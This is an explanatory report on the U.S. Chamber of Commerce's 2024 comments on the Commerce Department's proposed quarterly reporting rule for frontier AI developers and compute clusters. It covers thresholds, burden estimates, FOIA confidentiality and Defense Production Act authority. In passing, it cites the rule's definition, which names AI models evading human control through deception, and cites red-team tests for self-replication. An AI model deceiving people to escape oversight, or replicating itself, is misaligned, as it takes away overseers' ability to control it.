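# The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's 2024 comments on the proposed federal reporting rule for frontier AI models and computing clusters

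## The reporting rule that the Chamber was answering, October 2023 to September 2024

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo a two-page letter on October 11, 2024, about a proposed federal reporting rule. The rule would require developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models and owners of the largest computing clusters to report to the government every quarter. The Chamber asked for annual rather than quarterly reports and for clearer instructions. It also asked the government to keep the reports confidential and secure, and to exempt them from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records.

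The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a private business federation that lobbies the government, not part of the Commerce Department. According to its *About Us* page, it is the largest business organization in the world, with members ranging from small firms to global corporations. It spent $76.2 million on lobbying in 2024, second only to the National Association of Realtors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal lobbying hit record $4.4 billion in 2024*.

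The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and surveys defense-relevant industries, proposed the rule. It used notice-and-comment rulemaking, the ordinary procedure for federal regulations. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an agency generally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and only then issues a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. The Chamber was therefore commenting on a draft that did not yet bind anyone.

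### The executive order and the January 2024 survey

The proposed rule originated in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. Section 4.2(a) of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports (Federal Register, 2023). Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to develop them, were to report "on an ongoing basis" on their training activities, security and test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large-scale computing cluster was to report its existence, location and total computing power.

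The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. BIS used this definition in its draft and gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

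The order cited the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law on industry's readiness for national defense, as its authority. Critics soon disputed that choice. BIS relied on section 705 of the law, which lets the President collect information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

BIS first used this power for a one-off survey. On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90 days ran out, it sent mandatory questions to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that the administration had used the DPA to compel developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results". It did not mention a survey. The law firm Mayer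 Brown (2024) connected the announcement to the survey only in September, after BIS had described the survey in its proposal.

Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (*AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, 2024). But Boak noted that the companies did not yet have to follow a common testing standard. Results from different developers might therefore have been hard to compare. A single survey also could not meet an instruction to collect information on an ongoing basis, so BIS needed a standing rule.

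### What would have triggered a report

BIS announced the proposed rule on September 9, 2024, and published it two days later in the Federal Register (2024). It would have applied to U.S. citizens and permanent residents, to entities organized under U.S. law, including their foreign branches, and to any individual in the United States. Universities and research centers could fall under it as well as businesses. What mattered was whether the person or organization was engaged in an "applicable activity", or planned to be within six months. BIS defined that term to cover:

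- conducting any AI training run that uses more than 10^26 computational operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster whose machines are linked by data center networking faster than 300 gigabits per second, and whose theoretical maximum speed for AI training exceeds 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity".

An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication. A cluster exactly at the speed threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs don't reach that speed; at 40 percent of it, the same work would take about 29 days. A developer could also cross the training threshold by running a smaller cluster for longer, and would then have had to report the run but not the cluster.

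The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second represents roughly 101,000 NVIDIA H100s, a standard chip for AI training when BIS wrote the rule. NVIDIA lists the most powerful version of the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that exploits a regular pattern of zeros in a neural network to double the speed of the main calculations (NVIDIA, 2022). BIS excluded sparsity, so the chip count is based on half the listed speed, about 989.5 trillion operations per second.

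The count depends on numerical precision, though, which BIS did not specify. The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, a format Nvidia also offers for training, so about 50,500 chips would reach the threshold at that precision. This lower count is arguably the more natural reading, since BIS wrote of a "theoretical maximum". Whether a company with 70,000 H100s reached the threshold would depend on which precision BIS meant.

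BIS took the basic thresholds from the executive order but changed the test for clusters. Under the order's interim test, a cluster's machines had to be in a single data center and connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second. BIS raised the minimum network speed, which would exclude some slower clusters. It also dropped the single-site condition, so the rule would bring in clusters spread over several sites. BIS left out the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, and said it would deal with those models in a separate survey.

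In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded these thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that the total reporting burden would be 5,000 hours a year. It added that the training threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, a study by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing goes into AI. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* relays an official's remark that the administration had set the threshold above existing models but expected the next generation to cross it. The law firm also calculated that the threshold was about 318 times the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

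Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates 4.6 × 10^26 operations for Grok-3 and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, about a fifth of the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. BIS could have raised the thresholds, and the order told Commerce to update them regularly. If they had stayed the same, a rule for a handful of companies would have covered steadily more of them.

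### The reporting cycle

A company with an applicable activity would email BIS each quarter, by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, to identify activities planned for the following six months. BIS, which set itself no deadline, would then send detailed questions for the company to answer within 30 calendar days. The company would have 14 days to correct any notification or answer that BIS found incomplete. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the company would have seven days but could request an extension.

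Suppose that BIS had adopted the rule unchanged in time for the notification date of April 15, 2025. An invented developer, Larch Models, plans one training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, from August 1 to September 20, on a cloud provider's cluster, so that only the training trigger applies to it. Its calendar might have looked like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | Larch emails BIS about the run, which falls within the six months to October 15. |
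| April 22 | BIS sends its questions. |
| May 22 | Larch's answers are due (30 days). |
| May 29 | BIS tells Larch that its answers are incomplete. |
| June 12 | Larch's corrected answers are due (14 days). |
| June 20 | BIS asks Larch to clarify a point. |
| June 27 | Larch's clarification is due (7 days). |
| July 15 | Larch sends its second notification, with the run still ahead. |
| August 1 to September 20 | Larch trains the model. |
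| October 15 | Larch sends its third notification, covering the finished run. |
| January 15, 2026, to July 15, 2027 | Larch affirms each quarter, seven times in all, that it has no applicable activities. |

A run of about 50 days would have led to ten filing dates over 27 months. The first round of questions, with one correction and one clarification, would have ended 18 days before the second notification. If Larch had planned a new run in the meantime, the count of seven affirmations would have restarted.

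Some of this calendar depends on how the proposal is read. In its explanatory notice, BIS described the reports as covering both activities in the quarter just ended and plans for the next six months, and the October entry follows that description. The draft regulation's instructions for the emails mention only the plans. Under that narrower reading, Larch would have had nothing to notify in October, and its affirmations would have begun and ended one quarter earlier.

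BIS also wrote in the notice that companies with nothing new since their last report could make "a simple notification to that effect", but it put no such provision in the regulation. In their first report, companies that had completed the January survey would have had to give only additions, updates and changes to what they had already told BIS.

Even with quarterly reporting, BIS could have learned of a large training run only after it had begun. A company that decided on April 20 to begin a run on May 1 would not have had to tell BIS until July 15.

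### What BIS planned to ask, and why

The emails would have carried little information. The substance lay in BIS's questions, which had to cover four topics:

- ongoing or planned work on training, developing or producing dual-use foundation models, including the physical and cybersecurity measures that protect the training process;
- who owns and possesses the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and how the company protects them;
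- the results of red-team testing, meaning structured attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company has done in response;
- other information about the safety and reliability of these models, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

BIS added that its questions "may not be limited to" these topics. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024), of the Institute for Law & AI, read this wording as giving BIS "extremely broad and flexible information-gathering capabilities". Bullock also pointed out that the duty to answer would be legally enforceable, with possible civil and criminal penalties, unlike AI companies' earlier voluntary promises to share safety information.

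BIS's four topics went beyond the executive order. BIS presented all four as required by section 4.2(a), but the order lists only training activities, model weights and red-team results, with no catch-all for "other information." The order had also tied red-team results to testing guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, and BIS dropped that link. BIS gave clusters less attention than the order had. None of the four topics covers a cluster's location or total computing power, so BIS would have had to rely on its open-ended wording to ask for either.

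BIS justified the rule as a matter of defense supply. It wrote that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI models, and that dual-use foundation models could further improve their products. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies were building such models, or had the hardware to do so, to judge whether it should stimulate their development. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Finally, BIS requested test results on dangerous capabilities because it wanted to prepare for adversaries and non-state groups who might use the models themselves, for example to develop weapons.

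Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) interpreted this reasoning as a signal to defense contractors that the government might use the answers to identify models secure enough for defense work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), instead called the information vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". The proposed rule contained no such standards. A company whose model did badly in testing would have had to report the result, but the rule would not have stopped it from releasing the model.

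BIS invited comments on the whole proposal, and especially on three matters. The first was the quarterly schedule, which BIS defended as a way to get timely information while letting companies plan ahead. It asked for views on the frequency and for alternatives. The second was how to collect and store the information, which BIS acknowledged was "extremely sensitive" and promised to treat as confidential. The third was the technical thresholds for models and clusters. The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, the date on the Chamber's letter. The Chamber addressed the schedule and the protection of sensitive information but did not mention the thresholds.

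## The Chamber's letter of October 11, 2024: burden, frequency and unclear instructions

Michael Richards, a senior director at the Chamber Technology Engagement Center, signed the Chamber's letter to Secretary Raimondo. He took a cooperative tone, describing the remarks as "general feedback" and promising to work with the department "to advance U.S. leadership in the AI ecosystem". The Chamber did not ask BIS to withdraw the rule or exempt anyone from it. Its main objection was that BIS had not justified quarterly reports. It preferred annual ones, mainly because they would take less work.

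### How many hours the reports would take

BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total for zero to 15 companies. The Chamber concluded from this that BIS expected each company to spend "a maximum of 333 hours" on all four quarterly reports.

The Chamber evidently divided 5,000 by 15. But that gives the lowest average that BIS's figures allow, not a maximum. The total is fixed, so the average rises as the number of companies falls:

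| Companies reporting | Average hours per company, per year | Average hours per company, per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | 83 |
| 10 | 500 | 125 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1,250 |

BIS did not explain how it arrived at 5,000 hours or how many companies it had assumed. It planned to collect the answers under an existing approval for its industry surveys and wrote that the extra hours did not change the overall estimate for that approval.

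Two other trade associations made the same calculation in comments dated the same day. CCIA, which represents computer, internet and telecommunications companies, called 333 hours an average in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024). That is correct if 15 companies report. In *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) treated 333 hours as the time BIS expected each company to spend.

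The Chamber's mistake made BIS's estimate look lower than it may have been. Eighty-three hours a quarter is about two weeks of one person's work. If only five companies had to report, BIS's total would come to about six weeks per company each quarter.

The Chamber wrote that "in surveying our members" it had found that the estimate understated the burden. It did not say how many members it had surveyed, what it had asked them, or how many were large enough to fall under the rule, and it gave no estimate of its own. CCIA and SIIA also cited industry experience without figures. If the three associations heard from the same companies, their agreement adds little evidence that the estimate was too low.

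Better evidence was probably available, because some companies had already answered BIS's January 2024 survey on similar topics and could have told BIS how long their answers took. SIIA commented on how the survey dealt with performance benchmarks and outside evaluators, which suggests that some of its members had seen the questions.

The Chamber also listed who would have to contribute: the teams that run computing infrastructure, build models, and evaluate and red-team them, the business teams that forecast customers' computing needs, and the lawyers supporting them all. If those five groups shared 83 hours equally, each would have about two working days a quarter. That seems tight for writing up red-team results, although 250 hours would give each group more than six days. The mention of customers suggests that the Chamber was thinking partly of cloud providers, which would need sales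 forecasts to know whether they would add a large cluster within six months.

Supporters of the rule thought the burden was small. Bullock wrote that the rule required little more than "an e-mail or two" every few months. That describes the notifications but not the detailed answers, which Bullock also discusses. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, agreed with BIS in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) that compliance would cost little compared with developing large models or running large clusters.

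That is hard to dispute in money terms. At an assumed $300 an hour, 1,000 hours would cost a company $300,000 a year. Even ten times as much would be a small expense for a company with tens of thousands of advanced chips. The Chamber made a better argument when it said the reports would take up "the time of many technical experts". Companies can't quickly hire more people who understand their models' test results, and the same people may be needed for safety work.

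### Annual, semi-annual or quarterly reports

Annual reports would have cut this work by less than three-quarters. A company would probably do most of the work for its first report, and BIS planned to let companies with nothing new send a simple notification. A company with four training runs in a year would still have to describe all four, but it could do the coordination and legal review once instead of four times, which would be its main saving.

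The Chamber was right that BIS had given little justification for the quarterly schedule. BIS had defended it as timely and easy to plan for, but did not explain why timely meant every three months. The executive order's phrase "on an ongoing basis" does not specify an interval.

However, BIS had asked for alternatives that would still provide timely information, and the Chamber did not explain how annual reports would do so. It also did not mention the six-month look-ahead. If BIS had kept that look-ahead but switched to annual reports, it would have received no advance notice of training runs that began in the other half of the year.

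Suppose that Larch Models, the invented developer, trains its model from November 1 to December 20, 2025, instead of in August and September. Suppose also that annual notifications fall on April 15, and semi-annual ones on April 15 and October 15. The table gives the date BIS would first hear of the run.

| Schedule | Larch plans the run in March 2025 | Larch plans the run in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
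| Quarterly, looking six months ahead | July 15, 2025 | July 15, 2025 |
| Semi-annual, looking six months ahead | October 15, 2025 | October 15, 2025 |
| Annual, looking six months ahead | April 15, 2026, or never | April 15, 2026, or never |
| Annual, looking twelve months ahead | April 15, 2025 | April 15, 2026, or never |

With annual reports and a six-month look-ahead, BIS would learn of the run 165 days after it began, when it was already over. Under the narrower reading of the draft regulation, BIS might not learn of it at all. A twelve-month look-ahead would solve the problem for runs that a company had already planned by April 15, but not for a run planned in June. To learn of that run in time, BIS would need a separate requirement that companies report new plans soon after making them.

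Semi-annual reports fit the six-month look-ahead, since each notification would cover the period until the next one. But BIS would get less warning than under a quarterly schedule. Larch would notify BIS only 17 days before its run. Even if BIS sent its questions the same day, the answers would not be due until November 14, after training had begun.

CCIA and SIIA asked for semi-annual or annual reports instead of quarterly ones. According to Bullock, the AI developer Anthropic asked for semi-annual reports and more time to answer questions. CCIA proposed 60 days for answers instead of 30, and argued that BIS would struggle to review so much information every quarter. Unlike these three commenters, the Chamber asked for annual reports without offering semi-annual ones as an option.

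The Center for AI Policy supported the quarterly schedule, but other groups wanted some information sooner. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a comment for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, Chaudhry (2024) asked that companies report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within one week of discovering them. Palisade Research proposed a five-day limit for reporting major capability improvements with imminent implications for national defense. The think tank IAPS warned in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that quarterly reports might miss rapid breakthroughs, and recommended that BIS also request reports between the regular dates.

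These proposals address the delay that any fixed schedule allows. A company that discovered a dangerous capability on April 16 might not report it for three months under BIS's plan, or for a year under the Chamber's. BIS could have partly met the Chamber's concern by requiring regular reports less often and prompt reports of important events. Companies would then have had to decide which events were important enough to report, and BIS would have found those decisions harder to check than whether a company had filed on time.

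### Which models to cover and what to ask

The Chamber complained about the "vast scope" of the reports but did not propose dropping any topic. Other commenters wanted to change both the topics and the thresholds.

The Center for Data Innovation argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* that computing power is a poor measure of risk, because a model trained with a lot of it might be harmless while a more efficient one might be dangerous. It wanted thresholds based on performance instead. But a developer can estimate a run's computing power in advance and can measure the model's performance only once training is under way, so a performance threshold alone could not easily trigger six months' notice. The Center for AI Policy accepted computing power as an interim threshold that BIS would revise over time.

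Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, asked BIS to review the thresholds at least every six months so that the rule would not come to cover ordinary models as computing power grew. It also asked what the rule would mean for an American who contributes in their free time to an open-source project that eventually crosses a threshold. The contributor may not know who started the project or what is planned for it. The Center for Data Innovation added that it is often unclear who "owns" an open-source model.

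These worries were probably more about the future than about 2024, since few volunteers have access to enough hardware for a run of 10^26 operations. The proposed rule applied to whoever was "conducting" a run, which would not obviously include someone who had only contributed code. But the rule did cover individuals, and BIS had not said whether contributing code counted as conducting a run.

CCIA and SIIA wanted companies to count operations consistently, and recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. BIS had supplied only one counting convention, which was that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations.

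Commenters also disagreed about how much information BIS should request. SIIA warned that collecting too much data could make it less useful, and wanted BIS to collect only what was critical to national security. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, called the proposal "thoughtfully limited in scope" in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) and asked BIS to be more specific about red-team results. It wanted the regulation to name tests related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication, which BIS had mentioned in its explanatory notice but left out of the draft regulation.

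Chaudhry, writing for the Future of Life Institute, would have gone much further, requiring companies to hand over the raw data from red-team tests and anonymized profiles of the testers. The Institute also wanted a national registry of large collections of advanced chips, with chipmakers reporting large purchases. The registry proposal would have extended reporting to companies that neither trained large models nor owned large clusters.

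### Whether to report the same cluster again

The Chamber wrote that the proposal "lacks the specificity that companies need", and gave one example. It asked whether a company that had already reported a cluster would have to keep reporting it in later quarters. The question was fair, because the available texts supported different answers:

- In the draft regulation, the trigger was "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. A company comes into possession of a cluster only once, so it would report the cluster once and then affirm for seven quarters that it had no applicable activities.
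- The executive order covered anyone who acquires, develops or *possesses* a cluster (Federal Register). Possession continues for as long as the company keeps the cluster, so the duty to report might continue too.
- In its explanatory notice, BIS wrote that a company would file every quarter for as long as it met the reporting requirements. But a company with no "additions, updates, or changes" could send a simple notification (Federal Register).

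Under the first reading, a company that keeps a cluster unchanged for five years would make eight filings: one notification and seven affirmations. If possession itself counts as an applicable activity, the company would have to file every quarter, or about 20 times. The questions that BIS would send after each notification matter more than the number of filings, and under this second reading the company could face about 20 rounds of them.

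BIS did not define "developing" a cluster, so it is unclear whether adding chips to an existing one would count.

Law firms also described the duty in different ways. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce, BIS Proposes Rule To Require Reporting From Companies* (2024) says the rule would place an "ongoing reporting requirement" on entities "possessing" such clusters. The summary in Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) refers to plans to "acquire, develop, or otherwise possess" a cluster, although the firm later gives the draft regulation's narrower wording.

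SIIA asked the same question about models and clusters "in continuous use". CCIA asked it too and, unlike the Chamber, suggested a solution. After the first report, a company with no new developments would only have to affirm that the model or cluster was still in operation. BIS could have adopted this by moving the simple notification from its explanatory notice into the regulation.

In its own comment, Mozilla also asked when an idea becomes a "planned" activity, for example when a startup has discussed a training run but can't yet pay for it. CCIA objected that the definition of "training" was unclear and asked for a list of activities that companies would not have to report. BIS had defined both "training" and "training run" as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including later fine-tuning. But it did not say whether to add the operations used in initial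 training to those used in fine-tuning. A company that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25 would exceed the threshold only if the two were added.

METR noticed a problem in the wording of BIS's request that companies describe measures "to improve performance on these red-team tests". If a test measures how well a model can help someone make a biological weapon, better performance means a more dangerous model. Even the Center for AI Policy, which supported the rule, asked BIS to clarify what information it required.

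Misunderstanding the rule could have had consequences. According to Winston & Strawn, willfully failing to answer a BIS survey is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The firm was unsure how much force the new rule would have, because BIS had not added separate penalties for it.

The Chamber asked BIS to clarify the requirements and then meet with the companies and organizations that might have to report. CCIA wanted BIS to consult earlier, while still developing its standard questionnaire. Earlier consultation would have given companies more influence over the questions and helped them estimate more accurately how many hours the answers would take. IAPS wanted a broader group to help develop the reporting standards, with a larger role for outside evaluators, civil society groups and other public bodies. Because so few companies were above the thresholds,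 BIS could have met with each of them separately.

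## Confidentiality and legal basis: what the Chamber asked and what it left to others

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce used only two sentences to request confidentiality, security and an exemption from FOIA. BIS had already promised confidentiality but had not mentioned FOIA. BIS had also asked for advice on collecting and storing the reports, and the Chamber gave none.

### What BIS had already promised

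In its Federal Register notice, BIS promised to protect all information submitted under the rule as section 705(d) of the DPA provides. That provision, found in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, forbids publishing or disclosing information obtained under section 705 if the President deems it confidential or if whoever supplied it asks for confidential treatment. Willfully violating this ban carries the same criminal penalties as willfully failing to answer a BIS survey.

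The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the ban through section 702.3 of *15 CFR Part 702*, which deems every response to its industry surveys confidential. Companies therefore don't have to request confidentiality, though the statute allows them to. When BIS adopted the regulation, it conceded that such requests were "likely to be redundant" (Federal Register, 2015).

The one exception is that the government may release the information if the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Presidents have delegated this decision to the Secretary of Commerce, who passed it on to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, the head of BIS. The official in charge of the reports could therefore decide to release them. Neither section 705(d) nor the regulation requires BIS to warn the company first or hear its objections. BIS had not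 promised advance notice, and the Chamber could usefully have asked for it.

The regulation may also fail to protect the quarterly notification. It covers information submitted "in response to a survey", which describes a company's answers to BIS's detailed questions, but the company emails the notification before BIS has asked it anything. BIS's general promise of confidentiality covered both, but it appeared only in the explanatory notice. A company could probably have protected the notification by requesting confidential treatment in the email, since section 705(d) applies to any information obtained under section 705. Adding a sentence to the regulation would have been simpler.

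### Whether a FOIA request could have reached the reports

FOIA lets agencies withhold records that fall under one of its exemptions. Exemption 3 covers records that another federal statute protects from disclosure. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies on the web page for an earlier survey, the *Strategic Materials Survey*, that their responses were exempt from FOIA requests and that it would publish the results only in aggregate. BIS did not repeat the FOIA assurance in the AI proposal, so the Chamber had reason to raise the issue.

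But BIS could not have created an exemption just by announcing one. According to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, courts generally look for a ban on disclosure in the words of the statute, not in an agency's interpretation of it. Suppose that a journalist requests the red-team results of Larch Models, the invented developer, and BIS refuses under Exemption 3. A court would ask:

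- **Does the statute deal with disclosure?** Section 705(d) does, since it provides that the information "shall not be published or disclosed".
- **Does it limit the government's discretion enough?** A statute can qualify by leaving no discretion at all. Section 705(d) probably fails that test, because the government may release information on national defense grounds. But a statute can also qualify by setting particular criteria for withholding or by referring to particular types of matters. Section 705(d) applies only to information obtained under section 705 and gives one ground for releasing it.
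- **Does it cite Exemption 3?** Only statutes enacted after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 have to. Congress last amended section 705 in 2003.

On its wording, section 705(d) probably qualifies under Exemption 3. Its weakest point is the lack of criteria for what the President may deem confidential. Larch could strengthen its position by requesting confidential treatment, because the ban would then apply even if BIS did not consider the material confidential. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists a similar tariff law, which protects information "designated as proprietary by the person submitting the information". A federal appeals court accepted that law in 1988.

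Exemption 4 would have been a useful fallback, because training schedules, cluster capacity and security measures are commercial information that companies normally keep to themselves. But BIS would have had to show that the particular information was confidential, which it could not do for test results that Larch had already published. Exemption 3, by contrast, could cover the whole submission.

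Congress has to renew the DPA periodically, and a lapse might have put the confidentiality of companies' AI reports in doubt. In a 2003 case about export licenses, the appeals court in Washington let the Commerce Department keep withholding records after the statute protecting them had expired (Department of Justice). But the President had extended that protection by executive order, and Congress later renewed the statute, so companies could not have been sure of the same result for their AI reports.

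CCIA wanted the rule to state that the reports were exempt from FOIA, while SIIA (2024) asked BIS to clarify whether they would be. Stating the exemption in the rule would have committed BIS to defending it, though a court could still have rejected it.

### Protecting the reports from theft and limiting their use

A ban on disclosure would not have stopped hackers, who would have had reason to steal reports on developers' security measures and their models' dangerous abilities. At a March 2024 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Representative Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, cited a warning that the government would be creating a "target list" for foreign adversaries. She added that hackers had broken into Secretary Raimondo's email account the year before. When Mace asked four witnesses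 whether Commerce could keep the data from China or other adversaries, two said no, one said yes and one called for a wider discussion of cybersecurity.

The Chamber's request that BIS keep the reports "securely" did not help BIS choose a method. Two other trade associations were more specific:

- CCIA asked BIS to set out its security protocols in the rule, collect as little data as possible and offer something safer than email.
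- SIIA wanted BIS to keep the data in an isolated environment, control who could see it and restrict copying. It suggested using a portal like the one through which software makers report on their security practices to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It also warned against emailing an encrypted file and then emailing its password separately, since a hacker with access to the inbox could get both.

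BIS had specified email only for the notifications and affirmations. It planned to give instructions for the detailed answers later, so it could have had companies submit those through a portal without changing the draft regulation. But even the notifications would have identified training runs and clusters that companies had not announced.

Anthropic also asked BIS to handle the answers securely, according to Bullock. OpenAI was more concerned with what BIS would collect and how the agency would use it. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", a phrase from the executive order.

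OpenAI's request addressed a risk that section 705(d) does not cover. The provision restricts publication and disclosure, but not how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the information. For its standard surveys, BIS assures companies that individual responses will not affect their eligibility for government funding. But in the AI proposal, BIS wrote that the answers would help the government determine which models were secure enough for defense products. A developer that reported weak security might therefore have lost business. The Chamber did not ask for any limit on use.

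SIIA's proposal to collect only records "narrowly tailored" to national defense would have reduced both risks, since nobody can steal or misuse information that BIS does not have. But BIS might not have known in advance which information would matter.

### What the Chamber said about legal authority

The Chamber's letter does not contest BIS's authority to require the reports. Its complaint about "justification" concerns only the quarterly schedule, and annual reports would have required the same legal authority.

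The Chamber had raised the limits of agency power a year earlier, on the day President Biden signed the executive order. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI EO Timeline* (2023), Tom Quaadman, who led the Chamber's Technology Engagement Center, called the order a step toward a risk-based AI framework but criticized its short, overlapping deadlines. He also warned that agencies "such as the FTC and CFPB" (the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau) should not treat the order as "a license to do as they please". He wrote that all agencies had to stay within their mandates from Congress and abide by the major questions doctrine. That would include the Commerce Department, but the statement does not mention the Defense Production Act.

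The major questions doctrine is a rule that courts use to interpret statutes. An agency needs clear authorization from Congress, not just broad or vague wording in an old statute, to claim a power of extraordinary economic and political significance, especially one that it has not used before. The Supreme Court's leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center, argued that courts might apply the doctrine to the AI reporting requirements.

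### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed the reports

Others had begun attacking the legal basis soon after the order appeared. In January 2024, Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* reported opposition from technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists. On February 2, twenty state attorneys general wrote to Secretary Raimondo that the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything". Mace cited their letter at the March hearing and called the use of the DPA "quite frankly, illegal". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, agreed with the attorneys general. He had recently served on the Chamber's AI commission but was not testifying for the Chamber.

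The critics mainly argued that the DPA exists to increase production. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, explained that presidents typically use the law to prioritize government orders, and sometimes to pay for new production capacity. Surveys under section 705 usually help the government decide where to spend that money. Chilson argued that the AI reports would do nothing to expand production and might discourage it.

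But section 705 lets the President obtain information and "require such reports" as may be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the law (U.S. Code). Congress explicitly added industry studies in 2003. A survey does not itself have to increase production. The government has to find out what companies can already supply before it can tell whether it should pay for more.

BIS made essentially this argument in September 2024. The attorneys general and Chilson had been responding to the executive order, which referred to the DPA only in general terms, so they did not fully address BIS's later reasoning. The connection to defense supply was still looser for some topics than for others. The number of companies able to build large models is clearly relevant to what the military can buy, while tests of whether a model could help terrorists make biological weapons are more relevant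 to public safety.

The DPA defines "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military production, which helps BIS. Bullock relied on this breadth. Mehra replied that the definition still has limits, and that the President's discretion covers only what is needed to carry out the DPA. Mehra wanted a clear "nexus", or connection, between the reports and specific defense needs, a test taken from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*. In that case, the Chamber challenged President Clinton's order about federal contractors, and the court struck it down because it conflicted with federal labor law.

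Mehra also conceded that a president could probably use the DPA to make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities, if the purpose was to guard against foreign adversaries. That concession narrows the disagreement to whether BIS had connected each reporting topic closely enough to national defense.

In a comment asking BIS to withdraw the rule, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, also argued that there was no emergency. Chilson had pointed out that the United States already led the world in AI, so there was no shortage to address. This is one of the weaker objections, because Section 705 does not mention an emergency and, as Mehra notes, the DPA is also meant to meet defense needs "during peacetime."

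Another argument was that the President had bypassed Congress, which was considering dozens of AI bills. Representative Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, replied that Congress was passing so few laws that the President had to act. Neither point settles the legal question, because neither pending bills nor a failure to legislate changes the powers Congress has already granted.

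### The novelty of an indefinite survey

The DPA has often been used outside weapons production, as supporters of the rule could point out. Bullock mentioned the supply of natural gas to California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis and decisions to block Chinese purchases of American semiconductor companies. These examples show that presidents of both parties have read the law broadly, but they are weak evidence about section 705 because they involved powers over supplies and foreign investment rather than surveys.

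BIS's own surveys are closer precedents. BIS had required companies, including ones that did not sell directly to the government, to answer questions about their finances, research and customers. According to Bullock, it had assessed the AI industry once before, in 1994. But BIS usually collected information once for each survey and then produced a study. Its regulations define a survey as a request for information that supports both an assessment of an industry or technology and "the development of a corresponding study". The AI reports would have continued indefinitely, with no final study planned.

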